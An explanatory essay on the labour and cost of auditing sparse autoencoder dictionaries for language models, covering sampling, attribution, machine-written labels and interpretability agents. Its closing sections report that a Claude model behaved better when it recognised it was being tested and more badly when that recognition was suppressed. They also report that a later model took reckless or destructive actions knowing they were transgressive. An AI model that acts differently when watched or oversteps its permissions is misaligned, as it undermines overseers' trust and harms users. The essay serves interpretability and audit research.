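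If each researcher worked 80 hours in the two weeks and spent all of it on the three close investigations, each investigation would have taken 27 hours with one researcher or 53 hours with two. The real figure must be lower, because the researchers also trained the dictionary, read the 50 latents and wrote up the results. But a full five-claim investigation would have taken longer than these did. The researchers set out to learn what activates each latent, what it affects and how the model computes it, but not whether a second model has a similar one, and they ran out of time to finish part of the tracing. Twenty hours is therefore a plausible but unmeasured estimate for a full investigation.

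### How many latents there are to read

Dead latents need no reading, so a dictionary's size overstates the work. A/1 has 3,636 latents to study, not counting the 168 dead latents and the 292 very rarely active ones that Bricken and colleagues excluded from their ratings.

Templeton and colleagues counted a latent in their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries as dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. By this test, about 2% of latents were dead in the 1M dictionary, 35% in the 4M dictionary and 65% in the 34M dictionary, which leaves about 12 million live latents in the largest. Some of the latents counted as dead may just be rarely active. A latent that activates at random, once every 10 million tokens on average, has a 37% chance of being inactive throughout a sample of that size.

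Better training can leave more latents to read. *Jumping Ahead* reports that two newer kinds of autoencoder have few dead latents, which it defines as latents active on fewer than one token in 10 million. The 34M dictionary would have had nearly three times as many latents to read if all of them had been live.

### Person-years for a whole dictionary

If each of *N* latents takes *h* hours, and a person works 1,800 hours a year, then

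$$\text{person-years}=\frac{N\times h}{1{,}800}$$

The table applies this formula to five dictionaries, using assumed times per latent. One minute is close to the pace Kim and colleagues recorded, one hour represents a thorough rated reading, and 20 hours represents a full investigation.

| Dictionary | Latents to read | Person-years at 1 minute each | At 1 hour each | At 20 hours each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
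| A/1, one-layer model | 3,636 | 0.03 | 2 | 40 |
| Gemma 2 9B, one layer | 16,384 | 0.15 | 9 | 180 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 1M | 1.03 million | 10 | 570 | 11,400 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 4M | 2.7 million | 25 | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 34M | 12 million | 111 | 6,700 | 133,000 |

(The Gemma figure includes any dead latents.)

A rated reading may take less than an hour. At ten minutes each, the live latents in the 34M dictionary would still take about 1,100 person-years, or about 60 years for a team of 18.

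Kim and colleagues call manual inspection infeasible for dictionaries of 16,384 to 262,144 latents. This is true of full investigations but less true of quick readings. One person spending 80 seconds on each latent could read all 16,384 in about 360 hours, or ten weeks of work. This would cost about $25,000 at the $70 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid their experts. A dictionary of 262,144 latents would take a little over three person-years. Agreement between readers is modest, so having a second person read every latent is probably worthwhile, but it would double the time and cost.

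For the 34M dictionary, even the quick reading would take about 150 person-years and cost nearly $19 million. Machine labelling is far cheaper. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that describing and scoring 540 latents with language models cost about $50, or nine cents each.

### Work that the calculation leaves out

Each figure in the table covers one dictionary for one part of a model, and the three Sonnet dictionaries all cover the same middle layer. A full audit would presumably need dictionaries for other layers too. The 32 public dictionaries that Ronge and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B, one for each layer, have 1,048,576 latents in total, so reading them all at one minute each would take almost ten person-years.

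A dictionary also leaves out part of what its layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction from A/1, the model kept 79% of the layer's contribution to lowering the prediction loss. Their dictionary of 131,072 latents kept 94.5%, but it has 32 times as many latents as A/1. At an hour each, reading all of them would take about 73 person-years instead of two. Each further gain in coverage is therefore likely to take more work than the last.

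The work would also have to be repeated for each new model. A team of 18 would need about six years to spend one minute on each live latent in the 34M dictionary, and by then the model would be out of date. Old labels might carry over where the new dictionary has a matching latent, but someone would have to check the match. Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data and found that many latents can lack a close match in another dictionary even for the same model.

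The largest omission is probably the interactions between latents, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the dictionary's size. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs. Finding incoherent splitting requires comparing latents in pairs. In a pair from the study by Kim and colleagues, one latent was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own latent. The fastest of the three researchers took 28 seconds per pair, and comparing every pair at that speed would take about 580 person-years. Kim and colleagues therefore had the researchers compare only latents with similar decoder directions.

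Comparing pairs still does not explain how latents work together to produce an answer. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits (networks of interacting parts) that its tools revealed for a single prompt of only tens of words. Those circuits captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that even with a perfect autoencoder, scaling up the analysis would still be difficult.

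### What could reduce the work

The time spent on the first few latents is a poor guide to how long the next thousand will take, because tools take a long time to build but little time to reuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that building the tools takes 1,000 hours and each latent then takes five more. Four latents would take an average of 255 hours each, while the 3,636 in A/1 would take an average of just over five hours each.

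Tools help more with some of the five claims than with others. Bricken and colleagues published activating examples, logit weights and ablation results for every latent in A/1. A program can also find the most correlated neuron, or the most correlated latent in a second model, for every latent in the dictionary at once. Specificity and sensitivity are harder to automate because each new concept needs its own proxy, and someone has to read the cases where the latent and the proxy disagree.

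Better displays could save time too. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), five doctoral students spent 30 minutes each exploring latents with a new tool. A common request was to see the whole text instead of a few words around the active token, because the excerpts sometimes gave too little context to identify the concept. The students also wanted to study related latents together.

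Studying families of latents could save more time than studying each latent faster. After investigating the "board" latent, the researchers in the two-week sprint wrote rules that found 586 others of the same kind, each predicting a different repeated token. These made up about 5% of the dictionary's live latents. If all 12 million live latents in the 34M dictionary belonged to families of 500, there would be 24,000 families. Spending 20 hours on each family would take about 270 person-years, compared with 133,000 for spending 20 hours on each latent.

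That estimate is very optimistic. The researchers say their detection method won't work for other families, and many latents may not belong to a large one. Investigating one member also doesn't reveal another member's exceptions, such as the Arabic-script latent's inactivity on "al-", so someone would still need to check a sample from each family. Large families can also add to the work, since a family with one latent for each token in the vocabulary would require a dictionary of at least 50,000 latents.

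The remaining option is to skip latents that seem too rare or too weak to matter. Skipping the 292 rarest live latents in A/1 loses little, since almost none of them are interpretable. But in a large dictionary, a latent may be rare because its concept is rare, and an auditor may be looking for such a concept. Weakly active latents can also matter, as the California latent did in the Kobe Bryant example.

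In a year, a team of 18 could spend an hour on each of 32,400 latents, about 0.3% of the live latents in the 34M dictionary. The team would have to choose them without having examined the rest.

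## Auditing a dictionary without reading every latent

The argument that nobody can audit a large dictionary by hand has three premises:

1. An audit has to cover every latent.
2. A person has to study each one.
3. People don't have enough hours to do so.

Spending an hour on each of the 12 million live latents in the 34M dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would take about 6,700 person-years. The time required would matter much less if auditors could safely skip most latents or automate the study.

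Whether an audit has to cover every latent depends on its purpose. An auditor can read a sample to check whether labels are generally accurate. An auditor who wants to know why Sonnet gave a particular answer can ignore inactive latents, which leaves fewer than 300 per token on average. Only an open-ended search for anything dangerous seems to require reading all 12 million.

### Searching with prompts and neighbours

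Templeton and colleagues had too many latents to inspect them all, so they searched for the ones they wanted, mainly by writing a prompt about a concept and looking at the latents most active on particular tokens. Many of these responded to grammar, punctuation or single words. The researchers therefore often used several prompts, kept the latents active on all of them, and dropped any also active on contrasting prompts without the concept.

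Contrasting inputs was especially useful for pictures, because some latents are active on almost any image. When the researchers dropped latents active on a picture of Taylor Swift, the top latent for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge was the bridge latent. The next three respond to San Francisco, the city's phone numbers, and landmarks and nature trails.

With more examples, a classifier can filter the latents. The researchers fitted a simple one to the latents' activity on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs and found latent 1M/570621, which responds to security flaws. When they clamped it at five times its maximum activation, Sonnet wrote code that could write past the end of its allocated memory.

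Comparing prompts can also reveal concepts that nobody had listed in advance. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet questions about itself and removed the latents that were also active on a similar question about the weather. The remaining latents included ones for robots, destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. This list is easy to overinterpret because, as the researchers point out, a latent for harmful AI might be active when Sonnet is explaining that its training made it harmless.

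An auditor who has found one interesting latent can quickly find related ones by listing its neighbours, as the researchers did for the bridge latent. But this won't find a dangerous latent that is unlike any the auditor already has.

### Ranking latents by their effect

The most active latents are often not the ones that determine the answer. Ablating every active latent would reveal which ones do, but each ablation needs its own run of the model. Attribution estimates all the effects from a single calculation:

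$$\text{attribution}_i=f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{g})$$

Here **g** is the gradient, which measures how quickly the difference between two next-token scores changes with each number in the activations. In an invented example, a latent with an activation of 10 and a $\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}$ of 0.02 has an attribution of 0.2. Another, with an activation of 4 and a $\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}$ of 0.5, has an attribution of 2, so it probably matters ten times as much.

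In the Kobe Bryant example, the latents for the Los Angeles Lakers and Los Angeles were among the five whose removal most reduced the preference for "Sacramento", but they ranked only 70th and 162nd by activation on the prompt. Of the ten latents with the largest ablation effects, only three were among the ten most active, while eight were among the ten with the highest attributions.

Correlating latents with a behaviour over many prompts does not solve this problem. Suppose two latents are always active together and equally strongly, but the later layers use only the second. The first will predict the output just as well as the second on any number of ordinary prompts, yet ablating it will change nothing. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that observed activations and outputs cannot, in general, determine the effect of changing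 the activations in a way that never occurs naturally.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A ranking based on observed activity put latent 102779 first, but ablating it barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised the probability to 0.403, although this altered the activations only a quarter as much. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

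Guo and colleagues' main comparison covers four models and eleven tasks. They predicted the effect of ablating each latent in two ways, from gradients and from a linear fit between the latent's activity and the output. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the correct direction in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. The linear fit did so in only 17% to 35%. This is worse than chance, partly because the fit used only the last token of each prompt. If a latent was active only on earlier tokens, the fit predicted no change, which they counted as wrong.

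Attribution estimated the effect of steering well when the researchers steered by up to a latent's highest observed activation. But at five times that value, a common setting in the Sonnet experiments, the true effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half the size of the estimate.

Attribution also requires an auditor to choose a prompt and an output to score. This works for a refusal, where the answer depends on one word. When a user asked Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, the latent with the highest attribution for "cannot" was a general one for harmful content. But the behaviour an auditor most needs to find may be one that no prompt has yet triggered, so attribution is much better for explaining known behaviour than for discovering new behaviour.

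### What a random sample can rule out

Random sampling doesn't depend on anyone's guess about what to look for. Suppose an auditor reads 300 random latents and finds nothing dangerous. If a share *p* of the dictionary were dangerous, the chance of this result would be

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the sample rules out shares above about 1% with 95% confidence. But 1% of 12 million latents is still 120,000.

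If only one of the 12 million latents were dangerous, a sample of 300 would include it one time in 40,000. The table shows how many latents an auditor would have to read for a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous one.

| Dangerous latents in the dictionary | Latents to read |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 11.4 million |
| 10 | 3.1 million |
| 100 | 350,000 |
| 1,000 | 36,000 |

The auditor would also have to recognise the latent as dangerous, and even experienced readers often disagree about what a latent represents.

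Sampling works far better for estimating average quality. If 240 of the 300 latents had accurate labels, the share across the whole dictionary would probably be between 75% and 84%. This range would be almost the same whether the dictionary had 12,000 latents or 12 million. A few unusual latents barely change an average, so a good average provides little reassurance about them.

### Labels written by machines

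Language models can label every latent cheaply. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a public system that prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model to describe each latent from 40 short excerpts with the activating tokens marked. They put the cost at $200 per million latents. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports costs from about $200 per million latents with a small OpenAI model to $3,500 with a larger one.

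Testing the labels costs more than writing them. In a detection test, a language model reads a label and judges which excerpts activate the latent. In a fuzzing test, it judges whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the ones that activate the latent. In a simulation, it predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token. The table gives the prices that Paulo and colleagues estimated for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using 100 excerpts per latent in the tests, and scales them to 12 million latents.

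| Task | Cost per 100,000 latents | Cost for 12 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Writing labels | $20 | $2,400 |
| Detection | $588 | $71,000 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $81,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $430,000 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $2.2 million |

Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation and seem to be about as good. When people graded 81 labels, their grades had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

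A more demanding test would replace all of a layer's activations with values predicted from the labels and measure how well the model still worked. That would show how much of the layer the labels explain. The 2023 paper on the one-layer model estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 latents on a single text of 4,096 tokens. A large model would have to make a separate prediction for every latent at every token, about 410 million in all. At those prices, a million tokens would cost $3 million to $6 million.

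Labels based on short activating excerpts also leave gaps in an audit. Paulo and colleagues used excerpts of 32 tokens and expect their system to do badly on latents that depend on longer contexts. Latents that rarely activate provide few excerpts for labeling. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, though that share fell to 5% when they used longer stretches of text.

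Some latents are easier to describe by their effects on the model's output than by the text that activates them. One in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores scored slightly higher when the system described their effects instead. An auditor who dismissed every latent with a poor label as noise would miss some of these latents.

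Once the latents have labels, an auditor can use a program to search the labels for dangerous concepts. If the program wrongly flagged one harmless latent in 1,000, the auditor would have about 12,000 false alarms to read. At a minute each, that would take 200 hours, which is feasible. Missed latents are a bigger problem because nobody rechecks the ones the program clears. Even if the auditor checked 300 of those at random and found no mistakes, the error rate could still be about 1%.

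### Agents that run experiments

A label based only on examples is an untested guess. Since 2025, researchers have built agents (language models that can use tools over many steps) to propose a description, test it and revise it.

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write four candidate descriptions of each latent, compose sentences that should activate it, and check whether they did. One latent in a Qwen model had the label "English negative contractions". GPT-5 tried "won't" and "don't", found the latent inactive on both, and narrowed the description to "can't".

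Across three models, with ten random latents from each of four layers, the agent's descriptions averaged 0.59 out of 1 when used to generate new text that activates the latent. Labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, averaged 0.30. The gap was much smaller for predicting activations in existing text, where the agent's descriptions averaged 0.71 and Neuronpedia's labels 0.64. The agent practises generating activating text while revising its descriptions, so the larger gap may overstate how much better they are in general.

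In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) automated the search as well. A user asks for latents related to a subject, such as Spanish or explosives, and the agent finds candidates by comparing prompts about the subject with controls. It then tests and revises their descriptions. One latent had been labeled as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology, but the agent found that it mainly responds to informal French.

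One of the revised descriptions ranked above the original for 64% to 83% of latents, depending on which language model the agent used. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agent could make up to four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final revision, on new text.

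The most complete of these agents, described in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), writes one description of what activates a latent, another of which tokens it promotes, and a third of how the two are connected. To test the first description, a language model wrote prompts that should activate the latent and similar prompts that should not. On 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, the agent scored 91.4% on this test, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. For descriptions of the promoted tokens, it scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an earlier method.

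However, the 91.4% does not measure specificity. The prompts that should leave the latent inactive are near misses for the description, such as text about dogs for a cat latent. A latent that was active on both cats and tax law could pass, because nothing in the description would lead the tester to try tax law. Finding such a second meaning would still require reading random activations, including weak ones.

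Liu and colleagues also found that what activates a latent often differs from what it promotes. The two differed in meaning for 70.7% of the 215 latents that had good descriptions of both. One latent activates on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Many of the differences are this mild, but an auditor who searches only descriptions of activating text could still miss a harmful effect.

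Their agent used about 758,000 tokens of language-model text per latent. Running it on 12 million latents would take about 9 trillion tokens and cost about $9 million, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. A major developer could afford that, so a shortage of human hours no longer rules out basic experiments on every latent.

It is less certain that the results would be reliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on attention heads and other model components whose roles had already been described in published research. The agent designed its own experiments and averaged 14 tool calls per component, but did no better overall than a language model that received a fixed set of results and answered once.

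Agreement with published work was also a poor test of the agent. In at least one task, the agent's language model seemed to have memorized the published answer. Some published answers were doubtful too. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 texts. An agent that correctly named the Arabic-script or Golden Gate Bridge latent would be equally hard to judge, because both are well known. Latents from a newly trained dictionary would make a better test.

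### What the dictionary lacks

Even someone who interpreted all 12 million latents correctly would have audited only the dictionary, and the model may use concepts that have no latent in it. The London boroughs are the clearest example, since only about 60% of them had latents in the 34M dictionary.

To test whether the dictionary covered a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a prompt that named the concept, then had Sonnet label the five latents most active at the last token. A person judged whether any label specifically described the concept. This test would miss a suitable latent that ranked below fifth or had a bad label, so the true coverage may be somewhat higher than 60%.

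The gaps are worst for rare concepts, and the researchers think they are probably orders of magnitude short of a full set. They also think finding every latent in every layer would take more computing power than training Sonnet did. The dictionary's training data contained no conversations in the format Sonnet uses with its users, and those conversations matter most in an audit of an assistant.

A dictionary can represent a concept without having a latent for it. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but someone who read the two labels separately might never think of the combination. A dangerous plan could similarly be spread across several harmless-looking latents.

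A larger dictionary may not contain the latents that an auditor found in a smaller one. One reader of *Scaling Monosemanticity* compared the 22 safety-related latents that the paper lists for the 1M dictionary with its list for the 34M dictionary, and found related latents for only seven. The paper's lists are not exhaustive, though, so some of the other 15 may have counterparts that it doesn't mention. Searching the whole 34M dictionary for each of the 22 would show how many have counterparts.

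### Audits of released models

Published audits have relied on selecting which latents to read. The search that led to the toxic persona latent, for example, cut 2.1 million latents to ten before the researchers read what activated them.

Developers now describe similar work in system cards, their reports on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) covers both changes in the model's internal representations during training and experiments that suppress its representations of being in a test. According to Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, some of these representations were active on a series of emails meant to tempt the model into blackmail. Suppressing them made the model much less likely to mention that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more often. Even then, it was at least as well aligned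 as earlier Claude models.

This result suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising them as tests, and nobody could have obtained it from the model's answers alone. The researchers didn't need to read the whole dictionary, because they were asking whether one known concept affected behaviour. The same experiment could not rule out effects from other hidden concepts.

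Another system card from Anthropic has separate sections on "unsupervised model diffing" and "targeted feature monitoring". Model diffing compares two versions of a model, so it can reveal a changed concept that nobody thought to look for, but it would miss a dangerous latent that was equally active in both versions. Targeted monitoring follows latents that researchers have already chosen, so it depends on how well they chose.

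The researchers studying Claude Mythos Preview, which was released to selected organisations in 2026, used attribution to choose latents. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that work, describes a dictionary trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The latents it gives as examples include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

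Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. If such evidence comes from latents with names like "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", it depends on those names being right. A latent with that name might respond to the subject of wrongdoing even when the model doesn't recognise its own action as wrong. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same task with and without permission. A latent that represents breaking a rule should be active only when the model lacks permission, while one that represents the subject should be active in both cases.
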